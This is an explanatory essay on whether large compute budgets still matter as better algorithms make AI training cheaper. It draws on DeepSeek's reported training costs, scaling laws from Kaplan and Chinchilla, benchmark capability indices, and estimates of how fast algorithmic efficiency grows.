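# Does scaling compute still matter when better algorithms make AI training cheaper?

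## Cheaper AI training and the doubt it cast on compute

In artificial intelligence, compute is the computation that developers use to train and run models, or the chips that supply it. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so training a model to a given level of performance takes less and less compute. Some observers conclude that large computing budgets will matter less. Others answer that developers will want more compute because each unit achieves more, and that those with the most will stay ahead.

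The dispute reached the stock market in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had released a language model called V3 in December 2024. In January it released R1, which is V3 with extra training in writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) claimed that V3 performed comparably to two leading US models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost $5.576 million to train. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. In DeepSeek's own results, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 79.2 per cent for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7 per cent.

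On Monday 27 January the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, fell by almost 17 per cent. The company lost $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), which NBC DFW called the largest one-day fall for any company in US history. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or equip data centres, each lost at least 8.7 per cent. Energy stocks lost more than $40 billion, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*, as investors wondered whether data centres would need as much electricity as expected.

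### What the reported cost covered

The $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and took 2.664 million chip-hours, a little under two months. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the figure excludes its earlier research and the trial runs comparing architectures, algorithms and data.

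DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost later, in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. The cost was $294,000, or 147,000 H800 hours at the same $2 an hour. This figure circulated as the cost of the whole model, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. It also excludes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a smaller model.

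Many researchers doubted that so few chips could have trained V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that the training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It calculates this from V3's published dimensions and a standard rule for how much text a model of that size needs. DeepSeek's figure is therefore plausible for such a model, but it isn't proven, because only DeepSeek knows how much text it used.

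DeepSeek's total spending is harder to establish. *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating costs at $944 million. It also listed expenses that the headline figure omits, such as research, salaries and the ownership of the hardware. One of V3's main innovations alone took a team several months to develop.

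This estimate includes a contested count of about 10,000 H100s, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that US officials later said DeepSeek had large volumes of these chips, while Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. High-Flyer also used the fleet for trading, and DeepSeek used it to serve its users, so $1.6 billion is not the price of V3, and neither is $5.6 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* puts outside estimates for the whole V3 project at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

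A fair comparison is between one final training run and another. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet's run cost about four to nine times as much as V3's. Amodei added that Sonnet was by then nine to twelve months old and still better at real-world coding, and he placed V3 near the level of US models seven to ten months older. Meta and DeepSeek both published their training hours, which allows a second comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times V3's total, for a model of similar or worse performance. The hours are roughly comparable because the H800, which DeepSeek used, computes as fast as the H100 and differs in the speed of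 its links to other chips. These savings are large, but far smaller than the ratio of several hundred that commentators got by comparing $6 million with the billions that US companies were spending.

### Operations, prices and algorithms

Developers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP are easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that training V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

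Developers use compute to train models, run them and experiment with new methods. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and doesn't need to be repeated once the model is finished. Running the model, called inference, takes additional compute each time the model answers, so the total grows with use. Reasoning models such as R1 need more compute per answer because they generate long chains of text before answering, and they tend to answer better when allowed to generate more. Compute for experiments is a large part of what the $5.6 million figure left out.

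How far a training budget goes depends on chips and on algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two with a pair of functions. Hardware price performance, *h*, turns an investment of *i* dollars into a budget of *b* operations:

*b* = *h*(*i*)

Algorithmic efficiency, *a*, turns those operations into performance, *p*, provided that the developer has enough data:

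*p* = *a*(*b*)

Composing the two functions gives *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), the performance *p* that a sum of money *i* buys. Both functions improve over time, so the same sum buys a better model each year.

For the first function, dividing V3's 2.9 × 10²⁴ training operations by their cost of $5.576 million gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, at the rent DeepSeek assumed. V3's design shows what improves the second function. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which routes each token to a few of its many parts, so only 37 billion parameters take part in the calculation. This gave DeepSeek the benefit of a very large model with the arithmetic of a much smaller one. Some advances involve both functions. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but quicker to process. That required chips that could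 handle the format and a training method that tolerates the rounding errors.

To express better algorithms in the same unit as more chips, researchers use effective compute: the physical operations in a training run, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose that a developer has $10 million for one training run and the same sum two years later. In the meantime chips have come to deliver twice as many operations per dollar, and a new training method reaches the old performance with a quarter of the operations. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.)

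| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Operations per dollar | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 × 10²⁴ |
| Algorithmic efficiency, relative to the start | 1 | 4 |
| Effective compute (FLOP at the starting efficiency) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 40 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost of matching the starting model | $10 million | $1.25 million |

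The chips double effective compute and the algorithm quadruples it, so it rises eightfold on the same budget. How much the model improves depends on how performance responds to compute, and eight times the effective compute doesn't make it eight times better. The example also assumes that the new method saves three quarters of the operations at every scale of training, but real methods may save more or less as runs grow.

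### Last year's model and this year's best

The top and bottom rows of the table show different costs. Matching the old model now costs $1.25 million, and that figure will keep falling as long as chips and algorithms improve. Training the best model the developer can make still costs $10 million, or whatever else it decides to spend. Efficiency alone doesn't determine whether that budget rises or falls.

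The cost of training a model to a given level of performance was already falling before 2025. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Nobody took either case to mean that the best models of the day had become cheap to train.

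DeepSeek's $5.6 million was the cost of coming close to models that US developers had trained the year before. In January 2025, many people conflated two different quantities by comparing that figure with what those developers intended to spend on future models. Amodei wrote that month that US and Chinese companies would soon apply DeepSeek's methods in training "multi-billion dollar models". It can cost about $6 million to approach last year's model and still cost billions to train the next one.

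The billions are the less reliable of the two figures, since they describe plans and come from an executive who was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Few firm figures exist for frontier runs, which produce the most capable models of their time. OpenAI has given no detailed costs for its releases, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 only that training a foundation model cost "much more" than $100 million. Figures for smaller runs are easier to find. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. That comes to about $4.2 million at DeepSeek's rental rate, so V3's low cost was no longer unusual. Like DeepSeek's figure, this one covers only the chip-hours for one model and not the research behind it.

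### Two readings of the episode

On one reading, DeepSeek showed that developers can do more with less, and that the industry had planned for more chips than it would need. If a few thousand second-tier chips are enough to train a model near the frontier, spending billions on computing does little to protect a company from a clever rival. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that models could keep improving through better algorithms even if the supply of compute suddenly stopped growing, and that export controls on chips can't completely halt progress in the countries they target. Some critics of the controls went further, including Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese developers to find these efficiencies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, rejects the prediction that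 demand for compute will fall, but says better algorithms would let companies buy less of it if AI were close to a finished product and the main task left were to spread existing chatbots more widely.

On the other reading, a method that makes small budgets go further also makes large ones go further. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently, and Amodei held that developers put their savings into smarter models. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reports a simpler point from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that whatever the algorithm, a developer would rather have more compute than less for training, for experiments and for drawing more answers from a finished model. DeepSeek's own chief executive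 had said that his problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, never money. Epoch AI expects V3's main innovations to remain useful in much larger training runs, which would give the biggest developers a reason to train at a larger scale than they had planned.

The interpretations disagree about several of the steps that lead from computing operations to power. The first is how much a model improves when its developer multiplies the compute. If the returns were small, neither a large budget nor an efficient algorithm would give a developer much of a lead. The next is how fast algorithms improve, whether their gains hold for both small and large training runs, and how much compute researchers need to find them. The interpretations also differ on whether developers and their customers respond to cheaper AI by buying fewer chips or more.

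Distribution is about the gap between developers. Better algorithms might let small developers close in on large ones, or might help all developers and leave their ranking unchanged. The last link is advantage. A company can lead a market for years while its rivals stay close behind, but a decisive advantage would require a lead so large and lasting that others could no longer catch up or resist.

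## How training compute turns into performance

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how much a model will gain from extra compute. These formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, predict a model's loss from its training compute, parameter count and amount of training text. Loss measures the model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. At a loss of 2, in natural logarithms, a model is about as uncertain as if it were picking from seven equally likely tokens.

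To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the loss of each. For each level of compute, they take the lowest loss any model reached. On a chart with logarithmic axes, these points lie close to a straight line, which researchers can extend to forecast the loss of a run that is too expensive to try first. A straight line on such a chart is a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by ten always reduces the loss by the same proportion. The slope of the line is the scaling exponent.

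Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer must halve the amount of text to double the size of the model.

### Two studies of model size and data

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute. The model's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40. They concluded that for a compute budget *C*, the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text only as *C*^0.27, so most of any new compute should go into a larger model. This advice influenced the size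 of GPT-3. By 2022 developers had trained models of 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They trained each size of model for several different lengths and traced the lowest loss at every level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of various sizes on each, and located the size with the lowest loss. As a third method, they fitted one formula to all the results:

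*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *k*₁/*N*^α + *k*₂/*D*^β

Here *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with *N* is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and the term with *D* is the loss added by limited training data. All three methods put the exponent for model size between 0.46 and 0.50, so model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold.

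Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at the scale of DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. The new division of compute was in effect a better algorithm, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much compute switching to it saves.

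Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had mishandled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down and looked worse than they should have. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs and rejected it. They first copied Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent of about 0.84, close to the 0.88 Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size. Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the initial phase when the learning rate rises, then lowered it further to 0.60. Tuning the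 optimiser settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, without lowering the learning rate during training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis by a different method. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, the tables that convert tokens into numbers, which are a negligible part of a large model but a large part of a very small one. Leaving them out seemed harmless in small models, but it led developers to misallocate very large budgets. When Pearce and Song removed those parameters from Chinchilla's formula and applied it only to models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

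Researchers have not settled on a formula. *Skaling* (2026) fits a different one, and at the compute used for frontier models, its recommended ratio of text to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. But in its own experiments, the laws held even for models with a few million parameters, provided that the researchers tuned each model rigorously.

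### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer divides compute well between size and text, the two-part formula reduces to one in compute alone:

*L*(*C*) = *A* · *C*^(−*a*) + *L*₀

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses *A* = 1070, *a* = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7, derived from the Chinchilla results. *L*₀ is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. More compute reduces only the loss above this minimum, called the reducible loss.

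| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.291 | 1.991 | |
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, a cut of about 30 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155) times the compute, or nearly 90 times. These proportions are more useful than absolute loss levels, because the constants depend on the text and how the developer splits it into tokens. The exponent is also uncertain. Pearce and Song report that a 2024 re-analysis, which claimed to correct small errors in Hoffmann's fitting, implies an exponent of 0.178. With that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a third, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

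The same formula shows how a better algorithm compares with more chips. Suppose that a new method reaches any given loss with 1/*e* of the operations, whatever the size of the run. A developer with compute *C* then gets the loss that used to require *e* · *C*:

*L* = *A* · (*e* · *C*)^(−*a*) + *L*₀

The loss depends on the efficiency gain *e* and the compute *C* only through their product, so a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers it exactly as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The developer in the earlier example, whose effective compute rose eightfold on an unchanged budget, would cut the reducible loss by about 28 per cent. If a method saves more at some scales than at others, *e* is not constant and this equivalence fails.

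Better algorithms also reduce how much a developer can lower loss by adding chips. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer can expect a tenfold increase in chips to lower loss by 0.061. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the same increase lowers it by only 0.043, because it still removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss but there is less left to remove. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues expect small and large budgets to converge in loss over time. If loss is the right measure, efficiency makes additional chips somewhat less valuable, which favours the view that big budgets will matter less.

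### From loss to capability

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but users care about what the model can do. Researchers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions scored from 0 to 100 per cent. As models improve, their scores tend to follow an S-curve, staying low while the questions are too hard, rising quickly, then levelling off once the models answer nearly all of them correctly. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such a curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. They inferred each model's loss from its size and training data rather than measuring it, so the fit is only a rough check on how loss relates to benchmark scores.

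*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the shape of the curve. If a correct answer requires *T* tokens in a row to be right, and each is an independent draw, the chance of success is *e*^(−*LT*), where *e* is here the base of natural logarithms and *L* is the reducible loss. For an answer of ten tokens, the losses in Gundlach's formula give a success rate of 0.3 per cent at 10²¹ FLOP, 5 per cent at 10²³, 24 per cent at 10²⁵ and 50 per cent at 10²⁷. Loss falls smoothly throughout, but scores on a benchmark made of such questions would stay near zero at first and then rise rapidly. The gains then shrink again, because once errors are rare, halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. Real answers aren't strings of independent draws, so the calculation explains the shape of the curve better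 than it predicts any particular score.

A single benchmark is informative only while models are on the steep part of its curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one index to get around this. Their method gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, and it chooses the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores through the equation

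score = σ(*s* · (θ − *d*))

where σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet the capability of the best models has risen in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 points a year. Fogelson and colleagues report that the index is also roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points. That relationship probably flatters compute, because the larger training runs also tend to be the later ones and benefit from better algorithms.

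In the table of losses, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, but it adds about the same number of points to the index. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. Each additional 0.19 points corresponds to a doubling of that length, so a steady rise on the index means exponential growth in task length. On these measures, a more efficient algorithm preserves or even increases the benefit of the next tenfold increase in chips. Whether returns to compute look small therefore depends partly on whether a customer needs a few more correct answers on an exam or a system that can complete tasks twice as long on its own.

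### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws describe pre-training. Since 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It produced reasoning models such as o1 and R1, which also use extra compute when they answer. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces a chart that OpenAI published with o1, in which accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rises smoothly with both training compute and the compute used to answer. The chart's compute axes are logarithmic, so here too each step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

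These new curves meant that a smaller training run could produce a better model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. It was also clearly better, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' index, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.60 for GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to how little compute developers had been putting into post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Most had been putting about 100 times as much into pre-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration,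 pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. These figures are rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model requires more experiments, more compute for each of them and more suitable training problems, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, but its explanation fits the spending estimates. OpenAI's projected research and development compute budget, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total effort behind the final run probably grew even though the run itself shrank.

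These savings run out as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. If post-training started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, two such increases would make them equal, and from then on tripling post-training would roughly double total training compute. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that companies already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he based this on "what people say on Twitter", so it isn't firm evidence.

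Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. That is hard to check because reliable figures for the training compute of 2026 models are lacking. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, calculated that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. The capacity of the hardware is easier to estimate than the compute actually used. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, could pre-train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. That is more than 1,000 times the compute of DeepSeek's V3, and would cut the reducible loss by about two thirds if the formula holds that far and the algorithms are equally good.

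### Where the laws may fail

Scaling laws summarise past training runs and aren't guaranteed to hold for larger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size but may break down beyond that range. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their curve had to flatten eventually, since loss can't reach zero.

The supply of text may limit scaling. The laws assume that a developer can always add fresh data of the same quality, and under Chinchilla's division a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much data. According to the two-part formula, a developer restricted to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could cut the reducible loss by little more than a third, however large the model, because the penalty for limited data would remain. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025)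 notes that most languages have too little text for ever-larger models and that repeating data can change how loss scales. It also cites a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Models have kept improving since then, so the forecast was at least too pessimistic about the consequences. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about ten times Chinchilla's total. Developers can also generate synthetic text, and reinforcement learning relies more on problems with checkable answers than on web text. These sources have shortages too, and Epoch AI lists the supply of good training problems among the possible bottlenecks.

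A model can also follow the scaling laws for loss and still disappoint in practice. GPT-4.5 is the usual example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that its technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to check whether pre-training had stopped working. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but Meta released them within eight months of one another, so their algorithms were similar. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its benchmark results were at least as good as the Llama trend predicts. So pre-training still worked as expected, but reasoning techniques had become a much cheaper way to get a similar improvement.

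Sutskever, whose company is betting on research, regards 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that has given way to an age of research. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do. On Gundlach's formula, such an increase halves the reducible loss, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as transformative. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* calls it premature to declare model scaling dead and warns against trusting forecasts from industry leaders, who have changed their minds on the subject.

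The most detailed critique comes from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist formerly at the AI company Cohere. Her paper *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. She says scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, while many specific abilities improve irregularly and researchers have too few large models to predict them well. Her earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. She credits better data and techniques such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which add little to the training compute. Hooker has a commercial interest in the argument because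 her start-up, Adaption Labs, is exploring alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks, according to Fortune (2026).

Her doubts about particular abilities are well founded. Ho and colleagues fitted their index to known scores, yet it still misjudges some models on some tests. For example, it underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a coding benchmark. Averages over many benchmarks are more regular, so a developer deciding on a large training run can rely on them more than on a forecast of any one skill.

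The comparisons between small and large models are weaker evidence against the importance of compute. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on about 22 times as much text. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size with the same compute, as a scaling law had predicted. The small models in Hooker's examples are also newer than the large ones they beat, so the comparison mixes the effects of compute and better methods. Among the Llama 3 models, which were trained with nearly the same methods, performance rose with compute. Her examples are good evidence that algorithms and data have improved quickly, but a developer with a large budget can use those improvements too.

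## How fast better algorithms cut the compute needed

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is the old method's compute divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same performance. The method in the earlier example, which needed a quarter of the operations, has a gain of 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain as a function *f* such that training with the new method on *C*/*f*(*C*) operations matches the performance of training with the old one on *C*. Most estimates use the same value of *f* at every scale.

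Researchers mostly agree that better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed for training, but their estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates for pre-training. Including their margins of error, they range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction each year. If chip prices stayed the same, matching the result of a $10 million training run five years later would cost about $6.2 million at 1.1-fold a year, $41,000 at threefold and $100 at tenfold.

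### Retraining to a fixed target

Researchers can measure the gain directly by training old and new models to the same performance target and comparing the compute used. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* converts this to a doubling of effective compute every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold growth a year.

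Estimates of the compute saved depend on the performance target and the task. Epoch AI explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown also found that in translation, a 2017 transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, a reduction of nearly fourfold a year.

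Retraining can also mislead when researchers test improvements one at a time and multiply the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the separate gains from several changes to a small language model, and their product was 21.7. Making all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9, because some of their effects overlapped.

### Subtracting the effect of compute

Retraining every important model would be too expensive, so most studies use existing models. These studies estimate how much of the improvement in performance came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

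The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training data and losses on standard texts. They then modified Chinchilla's two-part formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

*L* = *E* + *k*₁/(*N* · exp(*gY*))^α + *k*₂/(*D* · exp(*hY*))^β

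Here *Y* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the growth rates in how efficiently models use parameters and data. Compute is about 6*ND*, so compute efficiency grows at the rate *g* + *h*. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, the researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold cut each year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation on updated data gave the same central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

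The same paper is the source of the often-quoted 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues calculated that figure for 2014–2023 by extending the annual trend, although later work dates it to 2012–2023. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so on a logarithmic scale, larger training runs accounted for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute.

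This kind of remainder includes anything that lowers loss without adding to the compute count, so the formula can't be used to tell a better algorithm from better training text. It is also hard to separate the effects of algorithms and compute this way, because developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified another problem with the formula, which assumes that every developer has the same algorithms in a given year. In practice, some developers have better ones, and they take this into account when deciding how much data and compute to use.

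The bias could make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and the estimate is too low. But a developer with much better algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more. Large datasets would then tend to go with weaker algorithms, so the formula would understate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which would make the estimate too high.

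Whitfill found one sign that the estimate is too high. The formula yields the exponent β and the annual fall in the data term, *hβ*, and dividing *hβ* by β gives the growth rate, *h*. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04. An exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. If the same correction applied to compute as a whole, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13 per cent a year (the ninth root of three is about 1.13).

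Whitfill calls this a "first-pass" argument because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 16.5 per cent when better algorithms were used with larger datasets, and as 93 per cent when they were used with smaller ones. The bias can therefore be large, but its direction is still unknown.

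A gain of only 13 per cent a year is hard to reconcile with comparisons of models trained with about the same compute. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI calculates from this and similar models that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the outputs of larger models.

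### An estimate from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues made another estimate in 2025 using their index of 38 benchmarks. To separate compute from algorithms, they first compared models within a family, which share a training method and differ mainly in how much compute they received. They assumed that capability θ depends on training compute *C* as

θ = *k* · ln *C* + *b*

where *k* measures the benefit of compute and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. Twelve of Meta's models, from the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, gave an average *k* of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to the index. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The best models were gaining 0.55 points a year in total, which means that better methods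 accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement.

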